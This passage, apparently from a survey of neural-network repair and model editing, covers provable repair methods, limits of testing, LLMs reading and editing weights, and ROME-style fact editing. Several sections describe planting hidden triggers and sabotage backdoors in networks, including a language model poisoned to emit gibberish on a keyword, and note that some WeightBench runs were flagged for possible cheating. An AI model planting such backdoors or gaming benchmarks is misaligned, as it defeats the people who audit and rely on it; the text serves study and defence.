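All of these are linear in w, b, v and h, so a linear program again finds the smallest change, which here lowers w to 2/3. No step depends on which neurons are on, so the method works on an ordinary network.

The method calculates the lower limit on a ReLU's output as c times its input, where c is a fixed number from 0 to 1. This limit can be too low but never too high. If the input can fall to −2 and c is 0.5, the limit is −1, although a ReLU never goes below 0. Any edit the solver accepts therefore meets the rule on the whole box, but the solver may reject edits that would also have worked. In later layers, where the incoming limits already depend on the edit, the method changes only the biases.

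Tao and Thakur tested PREPARED on networks and properties from the 2022 verification competition. It repaired all 423 cases with a single violated property, each within 45 seconds. Two alternatives that combined earlier editing methods with a verifier repaired 185 and 117 with a ten-minute limit. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED solved 62 of 66 cases within an hour, while the alternatives solved 48 and 45.

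The method can also restrict its edits to the last few layers, which keeps the linear program manageable for larger models. Tao and Thakur used this to make BERT, a language model that classifies text, give the same classification when its input changes slightly. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses similar bounds to repair the last layer of networks with biased predictions.

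### WARP: listed sentences and a small radius

BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its last layer has only one row of weights per class, which leaves little room to make many corrections at once. In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore edited the layer before it, which has 768 × 768 weights. They repaired BERT and a smaller version, DistilBERT, on two tasks: judging whether a text is positive, and whether one sentence follows from another. The repairs targeted 47 to 108 sentences altered to fool such models.

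For each sentence, the method looks at the gap between the score of the right class and that of its strongest rival. A nonlinear function follows the edited layer, so the effect of a weight change on the gap is only approximately linear:

gap(W + ΔW) ≈ gap(W) + a·ΔW

The solver looks for a small ΔW that raises the gap to at least 1 for every faulty sentence and keeps it above 0.3 for a list of sentences the model already gets right. The program then measures the real gaps and repeats both steps until every faulty sentence passes. The guarantee for these sentences therefore comes from running the finished model on each one. All the faulty sentences passed in every configuration, and the repairs took 9 to 77 seconds.

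Hsu and colleagues extend the guarantee to a small neighborhood. If L is the most that the gap can change per unit of distance, the verdict cannot flip within

ε = gap / (2L)

of a repaired sentence. This distance is between lists of internal activations, and real rewordings are usually much further away. The team tried 1,207 new adversarial sentences on DistilBERT. Only five were within 20 times the certified radius of a repaired sentence, and the median distance was 37 times the radius. The model's accuracy on such sentences did rise from about 22 to 69 percent, but this is a test result that the proof doesn't explain.

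Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 6 to 15 points, compared with 5 to 18 for fine-tuning the whole model. Without the list of sentences to preserve, DistilBERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews dropped to 0.8 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the solver had apparently corrected the 108 faulty sentences by reversing the classifier's predictions, which a proof about only the listed inputs does not rule out.

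### FORGE: checking the text before keeping the edit

A model that writes text has no single right answer to aim for. The same team (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in *FORGE*, repair toxic statements about gender in five models, from GPT-2 up to models with 3 billion parameters. For each prompt, the program works as follows:

1. The model writes a continuation, always choosing the token (a word or part of a word) with the highest score.
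2. A separate toxicity classifier rates the text after each token, and the program notes where the rating first exceeds 0.1.
3. The program removes each of the last five tokens in turn to see which contributes most to the rating.
4. It tries 30 alternatives in that position and sorts them into toxic and acceptable.
5. A solver changes the output layer so that the best acceptable token outscores the leading toxic ones.
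6. The model writes the whole continuation again. The program keeps the edit if the toxicity rating has risen by no more than 0.02, and otherwise undoes it.

The calculation in step 5 is exact. The output layer multiplies the model's internal state h by one row of weights per token, and nothing nonlinear follows, so the gap between two tokens is

(W_acceptable − W_toxic)·h

The solver can require a gap of at least 0.1 and get exactly that. Further constraints protect earlier repairs and 50 neutral prompts.

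Step 6 is necessary because the constraints cover only a few toxic tokens. Another toxic token could become the most likely, or the toxic statement could appear later in the sentence. The check is fairly loose because it limits how much each edit can raise the rating but doesn't require a rating below 0.1. The program may make up to 15 edits per prompt, so the rating could in principle rise by 0.3. All nine GPT-2 prompts that needed repair ended up below the threshold, and the program kept 16 of 17 trial edits.

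On 1,886 other prompts, a measure of how unequally toxic the models are toward different groups fell by 70 to 88 percent. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6 to 20 percent. Fine-tuning on the same few dozen prompts ruined the models' language, but this comparison is somewhat unfair because the training ran too long. With early stopping, fine-tuning GPT-2 reduced bias by 83 percent and raised perplexity by 23 percent, while FORGE reduced bias by 72 percent and raised perplexity by 7 percent.

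FORGE can also use an editor that changes middle layers and offers no exact guarantee about token scores. This editor reduced bias more than the solver did on three of the five models, so the repair doesn't seem to need the proof about individual tokens to carry over to new prompts.

### The cost of proof as networks grow

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Largest model | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
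| Decoupled network, points | Listed inputs | 727,626 parameters | 752 photos in 8.5 minutes |
| Decoupled network, regions | Lines and flat slices | 88,010 parameters | 100 lines in 18 seconds to 11 minutes |
| REASSURE | The linear pieces it patches (its wider guarantees are in dispute) | About 60 million parameters | 87 pieces of a small network in 2.5 seconds |
| PREPARED | A whole region | BERT | Up to 45 seconds per competition property |
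| WARP | Listed sentences and a small radius in activation space | BERT | 9 to 77 seconds |
| FORGE | Listed prompts, as rated by a classifier | 3 billion parameters | At most 5 minutes per prompt |

FORGE handles the largest models partly because its guarantee is the weakest and it allows only a narrow family of weight changes. GPT-2's output layer has about 39 million weights, but the solver computes only 3,072 numbers, and the program uses them to calculate the change to every weight.

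Proofs for whole regions are harder because repair puts one search inside another. It requires searching for weights that leave no bad input, and verifying each choice of weights requires its own search for bad inputs. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* places the repair problem in complexity classes above NP and conjectures that it is as hard as any problem in them. PREPARED is fast because it uses approximate bounds, but this means it can miss valid repairs. As with any certificate, someone has to redo the proof after further training.

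### What a rule for open-ended text would need

The rule "Never explain how to make a nerve agent" applies to every prompt that asks how to make one, in any wording or language. No known set of inequalities describes those prompts. A box around one prompt's activations misses most paraphrases and contains points that no text produces.

The rule also needs a definition that a program can check. FORGE uses a toxicity classifier, so its guarantee covers only that classifier's ratings. If the classifier misses a polite insult, the edit can pass the check even though the model can still produce that insult.

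The number of possible answers is another difficulty. A model that writes 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts, and each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. FORGE follows only the path on which the model always picks the most likely token. Chat systems often pick tokens partly at random, so they can take other paths, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

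Controllers pose a similar problem. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) repairs a controller while accounting for the future behavior each change leads to. Its guarantees cover the whole controller-environment loop. The main remaining challenge is scaling the method to systems with more variables, and a language model's state has vastly more.

Some recent work proves other kinds of properties in large language models. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) enforce exact limits on a network's gradients, which measure how strongly each input affects the output. They tested the method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Such a limit can control how much a word in the prompt affects the output, but not what the model writes.

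A ban on particular words is far easier to guarantee, because a fixed component around the model can block the listed tokens for every prompt. However, the model's output can still convey the same idea in other words.

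## Can testing show that an edit has worked?

Most people who edit a neural network check the result on a set of test inputs and accept the edit if the unwanted behavior is gone and the useful behaviors remain. Uddin and colleagues prove that for any finite set of test inputs, some edited network passes every test and still has the behavior its editor tried to remove.

### Removing one skill and keeping another

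Their simplest networks have a single hidden layer and one output per skill. A skill is active on an input when its output is above zero. If g is the edited network, A the skill to remove and B the skill to keep, the editor makes two kinds of claim:

- Removal: g_A(x) ≤ 0 for every x in a region where the original network had g_A(x) > 0.
- Preservation: g_B(x) is above zero throughout a region where B should be active, and at or below zero throughout a region where it should not.

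Each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every input. The solver Z3 takes the weights as exact fractions and either proves the claim for the whole box or returns a counterexample.

The certified radius measures how far beyond its box a claim still holds. The program expands the box by ε on every side, stopping at the limits of the input domain, and searches for the largest ε at which the claim holds. In one network with two inputs, skill B should be active when the second input is above 0.5, and the box covers values of that input from 0.6 to 1. The radius was 0.0961 both before and after the edit, so the guarantee still reaches down to 0.5039, and by this measure the edit did not harm B.

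A network can still respond to the input behind a skill after the skill has been removed. To measure this, the team used Z3 to bound how much g_A can change between two inputs that differ only in the feature A depends on. In a network with separate circuits for A and B, the edit cut this bound from 22 to less than 0.001. In a network with entangled circuits, the bound fell only from 63 to 10, although the removal claim held there too.

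### Three neurons between the test points

The theorem starts from any finite set of tests and any number δ above zero, however small. It guarantees that there is a network and an edit with these properties:

1. The original network meets the full specification for both skills.
2. The edited network passes every test for the removal of A, and it provably preserves B.
3. A survives in part of the removal region, and this part makes up less than a share δ of the region.

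The proof builds such a network. The tests contain only finitely many values of the first input, x₀, so there are gaps between neighboring values. Pick a point c inside a gap and a width w small enough that no test value lies between c − w and c + w. Three neurons then compute

tent(x₀) = β[ReLU(x₀ − (c − w)) − 2·ReLU(x₀ − c) + ReLU(x₀ − (c + w))]

Below c − w, all three neurons are off and the tent is zero. The first neuron turns on at c − w, and the output rises with slope β until it reaches βw at c. The second neuron turns on at c, and the output falls with slope −β until it reaches zero at c + w. The third neuron turns on at c + w, and the tent stays at zero from there because the three slopes, β, −2β and β, cancel.

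The network also has a main group of neurons that carries skill A, and the output for A has a bias that is lower by βw/2. Before the edit the main group easily makes up for this. The editor then switches off the main group but misses the three neurons, which leaves

g_A(x) = tent(x₀) − βw/2

This is negative at every test point and positive wherever x₀ is within w/2 of c.

Suppose the test points are 0.002 apart, c is halfway between two of them, w is 0.0006 and β is 1,000. The tent then has a peak of 0.6 and a base 0.0012 wide, so it fits between the two test points. The edited output is −0.3 at every test point, but it rises to +0.3 at c and is above zero in a band 0.0006 wide.

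Uddin and colleagues built a network with a surviving band of this width. The network passed 40,401 tests on a 201 × 201 grid, as well as tests on a coarser grid and 300 random inputs. Z3 proved that skill B was intact, but it also found an input on which skill A still worked.

A finer grid would expose this band, but a narrower tent would fit between the points of the finer grid. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help either if the procedure is deterministic, because any such procedure that approves a good edit would also approve some bad one. If it approves an edit that did remove the skill, a bad edit can be made by adding a tent that is zero at every input the procedure tested. The procedure would then run the same tests, get the same results and approve the edit, even though the skill survives inside the tent.

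### Random tests, and how often the problem occurs

The argument depends on knowing where the tests will be. If the tester draws inputs at random after the network is finished, nobody can arrange a tent to avoid them. When the skill survives in a share δ of the region, m uniform random tests all miss it with probability

(1 − δ)^m

If a behavior survives the edit on one in a million inputs, 100,000 random tests have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. If m random tests find nothing, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the surviving share is below roughly 3/m. Random testing can therefore show that this share is small, but not that it is zero. The theorem doesn't cover testers who both randomize and adapt, or methods that inspect the weights, such as checking with Z3.

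It also doesn't imply that ordinary training produces such networks. To find out, the team trained 80 networks for each number of inputs from two to five, edited them, and searched for edits that passed the tests but failed the proof. They found none in the networks with two or three inputs, and three in the 160 networks with four or five. All three had passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the checks on skill B. Another two million random inputs hit none of the surviving pockets, which puts their share of the input domain below 1.5 in a million.

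These failures are rare and very small. They would hardly matter to a user who sends ordinary inputs, but could matter to an attacker who searches for inputs that trigger them. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training, tend to succeed on inputs that the developers' tests didn't cover. Three cases are too few to tell whether such failures become more common as networks grow.

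### Switching neurons off or pushing them down

The same framework makes it possible to compare two ways of removing a skill. Ablation switches chosen neurons off. Steering, in its most targeted form, subtracts a fixed dose s from what goes into each of them. For networks with one hidden layer, the outputs are related by

steered output = ablated output + Σⱼ Wⱼ·ReLU(preⱼ(x) − s)

where preⱼ(x) is the value that neuron j would have before its ReLU without steering, and Wⱼ is its weight on the output. Once s is at least as large as every preⱼ(x) can get, the sum is zero and the two edits are identical.

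Below that dose, increasing the steering can make the result worse. In the paper's example, three neurons have the constant values 1, 2 and 3, their weights on skill A are 4, −4 and 2, and the output has a bias of −1.

| Dose | Output for A | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 − 8 + 6 − 1 = 1 | Present |
| 1 | 0 − 4 + 4 − 1 = −1 | Removed |
| 2 | 0 + 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 | Present |
| 3 | 0 + 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Removed |

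A dose of 1 silences the first neuron. Going on to 2 silences the second, which had been holding the output down, so the skill returns. A tester who finds that one dose works can't assume that a larger one is safer. (If all the weights on A are zero or positive, this cannot happen.)

Steering usually changes activations along a direction that involves many neurons, including some that other skills use. For a given input, the output for B then shifts in proportion to the dose until some neuron turns on or off. Uddin and colleagues steered one network along the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs. B's certified radius fell from 0.0996 without steering to 0.0908 at a dose of 4 and 0.0656 at a dose of 16, and larger doses eventually broke B. In a small transformer, no dose both removed A and preserved B.

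Ablation provably has no effect on B when none of the ablated neurons feeds into it. But real circuits may overlap. In one transformer, ablating the circuit for A reduced B's certified radius from 0.034 to 0.013. The exact results about doses also apply only to networks with a single hidden layer, because in deeper networks the leftover sum passes through further nonlinear steps.

### How far the proofs reach

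The largest transformer that Z3 could handle within the five-minute limit represents each token with eight numbers. With one attention head and six tokens, a proof that allowed for noise took 230 seconds. With 12 numbers per token, the proof exceeded the limit.

For a more standard transformer, with 64 numbers per token and two layers, the team switched to sound but approximate bounds. They certified removal for noise of up to 0.0091 in the token representations. An attack found a counterexample at 0.03, so the true limit lies between these values. Replacing a single token shifts the representation by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified distance, so the proof, as with WARP's repaired sentences, covers only changes far smaller than a rewording.

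The skills in these experiments also have exact definitions, such as whether the input contains more of one quotation mark than of another. Many real harms have no such definition. Testing depends less on exact definitions, because people can judge each output that appears.

### Language models that edit weights

The theorem does not apply to Z3 because Z3 works from the weights. Another method that works from the weights drew wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, read the raw weights of other networks and write new ones. In this method, which they named weight-space programming, the language model reasons about what each part of a network computes, or should compute, and changes the weights accordingly, without a training loop.

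In one experiment, a simulated car had to back up before jumping over a strip, and its controller had failed in all 256 trial runs. Astra changed 6,073 of the controller's 171,664 weights in a single reply, without tools, and the controller then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) considers the measurement solid but notes that it covers one task and one edit.

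The best-known edit was to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Astra, which had a Python session and could run the model 50 times, subtracted one direction from 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016 percent of the total. On a mathematics test, the share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33 percent, and the score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent. The edit reduced the repetition but added no mathematical knowledge. A similar attempt on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself in this way, raised its score only from 6.8 to 7.7 percent at best.

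The edit itself is also less novel than how Astra arrived at it. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit amounts to a form of steering, and *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) gets the same effect with a linear program that changes an eighth as many weights.

When a language model writes a whole network, it seems to devise a program first and then express it in weights, which makes the network almost a readable model. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, examined a network that Astra wrote for the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Two language models, working separately and without running the network, translated it into Python programs that chose the same move in all 49,189 game states the team tried.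 *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with unpublished games.

Trained networks are harder to read. Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, and Astra usually worked out where objects appear on the board but not what the actions do. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 calculated accurately with individual weights but guessed their meaning from familiar datasets. It mistook a network trained on satellite images for one trained on animal photos. A language model's explanation of its own edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit is right, so somebody has to check the edited network.

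### Planted flaws in radiotherapy networks

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, carried out such checks on a large scale. Their networks screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. Each request consists of eight numbers, and the network must either pass it to automated planning or escalate it to staff. The protocol requires escalation if any of four conditions holds:

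- The dose that most of the tumor area must receive is above the maximum dose allowed anywhere in it.
- Too much of the jawbone lies inside the area to meet the limit for the jaw.
- The dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- The request names a structure that is missing from the patient's data.

The researchers planted flaws in the networks through the training data. For some networks, one condition always occurred with another during training, so the network never learned to respond to the first alone. Others learned an outdated dose limit for the spinal cord that was off by 3 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. A third group had a hidden trigger meant to make them pass requests with a missing structure if the tumor area had a volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimeters. The main panel had 18 flawed networks with 433 parameters each, and further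 tests used networks with up to 4,801.

Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, but no data and no way to run code. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 networks. These were all 12 with a missing condition, all three with the outdated limit, and one of the three with a trigger.

The outdated limit shows how such reading can work. Suppose a neuron has a weight of w on the lowest cord dose that the anatomy allows and −w on the cord limit in the request. Its bias is b, and the network divides doses by 10. The neuron turns on when the limit falls short by more than

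−10b/w gray

With w = 1 and b = −0.26, for instance, it turns on only at a shortfall of 2.6 gray. Changing the bias to zero makes it respond to any shortfall. Opus found the shifted limits by calculating these points and repaired them by changing one to three biases.

All 16 repairs eliminated the errors in the region of the planted flaw. The median repair changed three parameters, and the largest changed 53. The researchers ran every repaired network on about 420,000 requests and compared its decisions with the protocol. Fourteen of the repairs made no correct decision wrong. The other two caused the network to escalate 2 and 18 requests that should have gone to automated planning.

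### Fine-tuning, tests and simple statistics

The same flaws could be found in other ways, some of them much faster.

| Method | Flawed networks found | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus reads the weights | 16 of 18 | Minutes to tens of minutes each |
| Opus chooses up to 150 test requests, without seeing the weights | 6 of 8 | 2 to 3 minutes each |
| Simple statistics on the weights | 15 of 18 | – |
| A program compares decisions with the protocol | 18 of 18 | 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks, including three healthy ones |

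The statistics work because a network that ignores a condition has small weights on the inputs for that condition. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) makes a similar point about Takehi and colleagues' game networks, where a few lines of code turn the first layer into a recognizable map of the game. But Nusrat and Nusrat chose their statistics knowing which flaws they had planted, whereas Opus had to decide what to look for. Opus was also not just guessing from the protocol, since without the weights it named the jaw condition as the most likely fault every time and predicted the wrong kind of error.

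Fine-tuning on 200,000 correctly labeled requests repaired all 18 networks, including those with triggers, in about three seconds per run. Each run broke between 0 and 114 decisions that had been correct, with a median of 3. But fine-tuning changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters, whereas a person can read a change to three numbers and see that the rest of the network is unchanged. The labeled requests also contained information about where the flaw was, while Opus had no examples to work from.

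A small edit can repair a broken rule and still introduce new errors. A script that was given the broken rule and wrote a detector for it into little-used neurons also repaired every network, but in six of the 18 it made up to 5,074 correct decisions wrong.

### Edits that fail in 16-bit arithmetic

Some of Opus's edits contained weights as large as 20 million, which make a neuron act like a switch. Computers often run networks with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The largest number the standard 16-bit format can hold is 65,504, and anything much larger becomes infinity. Subtracting infinity from infinity gives an undefined result.

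Eight edits in the study, one of them by a smaller model, contained weights of 100,000 or more, and all eight failed in this format. In seven, the score became undefined for every request. The networks escalate a request only if its score is above zero, which an undefined score is not, so these seven sent every request to automated planning. Their accuracy fell to 24.8 percent, the share of requests that belong there. Another repair had weights of 50,000. Its accuracy fell to 78.5 percent, and almost all of its errors were missed escalations.

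These edits had passed hundreds of thousands of tests at normal precision. The results were correct, but a faster system would run a different calculation from the one tested. Anyone who edits a network has to test it in the number format it will use.

Proofs can have the same gap. Uddin and colleagues constructed a claim that is exactly true but has no margin, and the ordinary 64-bit program violated it by about 10⁻¹⁶ on roughly a quarter of the region. So they proved the main claims about their small networks again with a margin of 10⁻⁹, well above the rounding error. That margin would be far too small for 16-bit numbers, which keep only about three significant digits.

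### Clearing a healthy network

An auditor also has to recognize a network that needs no repair, and Opus was much worse at this. Nusrat and Nusrat gave it five such networks. When Opus reached no verdict within its time or output limit, they usually told it to answer immediately.

It cleared only two of the five healthy networks without being forced to give a verdict, one after 16 minutes and the other in a second attempt that took 38. When forced, it cleared a third but called that verdict tentative. It also had to be forced on the fourth, where it wrongly reported a flaw and changed two parameters, which made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A safety filter in the software interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks, so these audits ran under worse conditions than most audits of flawed networks.

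Showing that a network is flawed should still be easier than clearing it, because one neuron with the wrong threshold is enough to show a flaw, whereas clearing the network requires ruling out every possible flaw. Opus also missed a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, four early networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Opus repaired the jaw condition in all four but didn't mention the missing structures.

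Inspecting weights also has a theoretical limit. Nusrat and Nusrat cite earlier work showing that an attacker can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

### What 420,000 tests can establish

The study's tests are strong evidence about how often the repaired networks fail. If 400,000 uniform random requests turn up no new error, the true rate is probably below 7.5 per million. A larger search, with about 20 million further requests on each of the 16 repairs, is consistent with this. Twelve repairs again showed no new errors, and two others that had looked perfect had one each. The two imperfect repairs of the cord limit wrongly escalated 3 and 38 requests per million.

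These rates apply to requests drawn evenly from the stated ranges. A hospital's requests will cluster around common prescriptions, where errors could be more or less frequent. The tests also left out requests within 0.3 gray or 0.3 cubic centimeters of a threshold, where either decision is acceptable under the protocol.

The tests also don't rule out a failure confined to a small region, like the tent. They easily exposed the networks with triggers, which made 354 to 473 errors in the main test, compared with at most three for the healthy networks. If a trigger had covered a region a thousandth of the size, the same test would probably have found nothing.

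A complete verifier could check a network this small against the protocol for every possible request, since the network has only 433 parameters and the protocol fits into a few lines of code. Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal methods to outperform the language model here, but they didn't test any. A language model could propose the edit and a verifier could then check it.

### Repairs to language models

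Neither part of that arrangement is ready for large models. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested five language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, writing or compressing networks. Scores range from 0 to 1 and rise with improvement on the target task. As a penalty for side effects, a 10-point loss on other abilities lowers the score by 20 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.40 on the 13 repair tasks, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.57 on the nine it attempted. When the network being repaired was itself a language model, no repair performed nearly as well as one fitted by gradient descent.

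Some of the requested edits were impossible because the network had never learned the necessary knowledge, and the right response was to leave it alone. The three Claude models scored about 0.5 on these tasks, no better than guessing. (All scores are lower bounds, because runs that an automated audit flagged for possible cheating counted as zero.)

Goworek and colleagues tested whether Astra could detect sabotage in a language model with 190 million parameters. They trained one copy to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then gave Astra the weights of that copy and a clean one as plain text. Astra identified the sabotaged copy in all 10 runs when the poisoned examples were present throughout training. When they appeared only at the end, it did so in 7 of 10 runs, which could be luck. It never identified the keyword, so someone testing a repair would still not know which prompt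 to try.

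## Can rules be rewritten inside large neural networks?

Researchers can edit a large language model by treating one of its layers as a lookup table and overwriting a single entry, although nobody can find a rule by scanning the model's billions of weights. The method works on models much larger than those in most proofs about weights. It also comes with a narrow but exact guarantee that, after the edit, one matrix turns one particular list of numbers into another.

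### A layer as a lookup table

In each layer of a transformer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. The block multiplies the token's activations by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats the input to W as a key k and the output as a value v = Wk. In a sentence about the Space Needle, the key identifies the subject, and the value adds facts about it, such as its city.

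Suppose the layer already stores a set of keys, which form the columns of a matrix K, and W is the matrix that reproduces their values with the smallest squared error. An editor wants to add a change Δ so that a new key k* gives a chosen value v*. The missing part of the output is r = v* − Wk*, so Δ has to satisfy Δk* = r. Because W was already the best fit, any change raises the squared error by exactly ‖ΔK‖², the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys. The problem is therefore

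minimize ‖ΔK‖², subject to Δk* = r.

Let C = KKᵀ, which records how heavily the stored keys use each direction. The standard method for minimizing under a constraint (Lagrange multipliers) gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ, where Λ is a column of unknown numbers, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Putting this into the constraint determines Λ, and the result is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column multiplied by a row. The factor C⁻¹ moves the change away from directions that many stored keys share.

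For an example with two numbers per key, let W be the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which returns every key unchanged. The layer has stored the key (1, 0) four times and (0, 1) once, so C has the rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The editor wants the key (1, 1) to give (1, 3) instead of (1, 1). Then

- r = (0, 2)
- C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1)
- k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 0.25 + 1 = 1.25
- Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.4, 1.6)

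The edited matrix has the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 2.6), and it turns (1, 1) into exactly (1, 3). But it also changes both stored associations, turning (1, 0) into (1, 0.4) and (0, 1) into (0, 2.6). The output for the key that occurs only once changes most. The total squared change is 4 × 0.4² + 1.6² = 3.2, compared with 5 if the editor had split the change evenly between the two directions. No edit that turns (1, 1) into (1, 3) can have a total below 3.2, because the new key overlaps with both old ones.

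### Snowy roads and fake iPods

Before anyone applied this update to facts, Bau and colleagues used it in 2020 to make an image generator draw trees in place of domes. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, applied it to image classifiers, including one that did badly on vehicles in snow. They covered the road in a single photo of a police van with a snow texture, then edited a layer so that the keys for snowy road produced the values for ordinary road. The classifier then made fewer mistakes on real photos of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Fine-tuning on the same picture didn't help. The edit caused the classifier to mislabel three of the 246 test images that contained snow.

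The second model they edited was CLIP, which matches images with text. Sticking a piece of paper with the word "iPod" on a household object made CLIP classify the object as an iPod. The team edited the model to treat the written word as a blank area, again using one example, and this corrected every such error in their test. Fine-tuning also corrected many of them, but it could teach the model to associate the word "iPod" with whatever object was in the training picture.

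These edits come closest to rewriting a rule in a decision tree, since "treat snow on a road as road" applies to every kind of vehicle. In a larger test with artificially altered images, editing with three examples from one class often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. However, there is no proof that the rule holds for every new image. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this edit would be a mistake if snow is the only way to recognize some class.

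### ROME and MEMIT

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which applies the update to facts in a language model. To make the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris", ROME works as follows:

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts followed by "Space Needle", and average the keys at the last token of the name. This average is k*.
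2. Use gradient descent to find an output vector that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original. The vector is v*.
3. Insert the pair with the rank-one formula, using an estimate of C from Wikipedia text.

The formula guarantees the new value only for the average key. A real prompt produces a slightly different key, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover even the sentence the editor had in mind.

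In practice, the edit usually works for that sentence. The same paper tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the false answer became more likely than the true one for all edited prompts and for 96.4 percent of paraphrases. For neighboring subjects, such as other physicists, the old answer should remain more likely, and it was in 75.4 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent before the edits. Fine-tuning one layer changed the edited prompts equally well but lowered the figure for neighboring subjects to 40.4 percent.

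ROME inserts one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands together. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main difference is that ROME insists on the new value exactly, while MEMIT accepts some error. Its update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where K₁ holds the new keys, R the missing parts of their outputs, and C₀ is the estimate of C multiplied by a weight that protects old associations. With the numbers from the two-by-two example, MEMIT would turn (1, 1) into (1, 2.11) instead of (1, 3), which disturbs the stored keys less.

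MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, and in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J it uses six layers. The first layer supplies a sixth of the required change, the next a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until the last layer supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits in one batch, the model gave the new answer to 96.7 percent of the edited questions and 89.7 percent of paraphrases. When the team applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, only 21.0 percent of the edits worked, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0 to 0.9 percent.

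### AlphaEdit: writing only in unused directions

Suppose the small layer had stored only the key (1, 0). The second direction would then be free, and an edit with the rows (0, 0) and (0, 2) would turn (1, 1) into (1, 3) without affecting (1, 0) at all. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict every edit to such directions. They multiply the change by a projection matrix P that removes any component the preserved keys K₀ use. This gives

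(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for those keys stays the same, however large the edit is. The restriction also rules out some edits. A new key that lies entirely in used directions, such as (2, 0), will keep its old value.

Real keys use nearly every direction at least slightly. AlphaEdit therefore counts a direction as free if the preserved keys use it less than a small threshold, which makes the equation approximate. The preserved keys come from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, so the equation doesn't cover knowledge outside that sample.

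The measured side effects are larger than the theorem might suggest. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9 percent of edited prompts, and MEMIT on 65.7 percent. But AlphaEdit's score for neighboring subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9 percent, compared with 51.6 percent for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's score probably fell because the neighbors' keys resemble the edited ones and share some of the directions the method treats as free.

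### Paraphrases and consequences

ROME's edits work in only one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" as separate entries with different keys, so changing both takes two edits. A person who learns that the Space Needle is in Paris will also conclude that Paris has that landmark and Seattle no longer does.

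Some consequences of an edit do follow, but the editor can't choose which. After the edit about Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL described him as a physician who worked with Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. These details loosely fit the new fact, but the edit didn't specify them.

High scores on paraphrases also give limited assurance that an edit will hold for other prompts. The standard paraphrases always contain the subject's name in the same form, and ROME computes its key from that name. An indirect description of the subject would produce a different key. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) note that slight changes to a prompt can often still bring out the original fact, so they test their edits with multiple-choice questions.

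### Why early success rates were too high

Model-editing scores near 100 percent partly reflect lenient tests. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) describes the usual measure, which counts an edit as a success if the model's loss is lower on the new answer than on the old one, even if the model would write a third answer.

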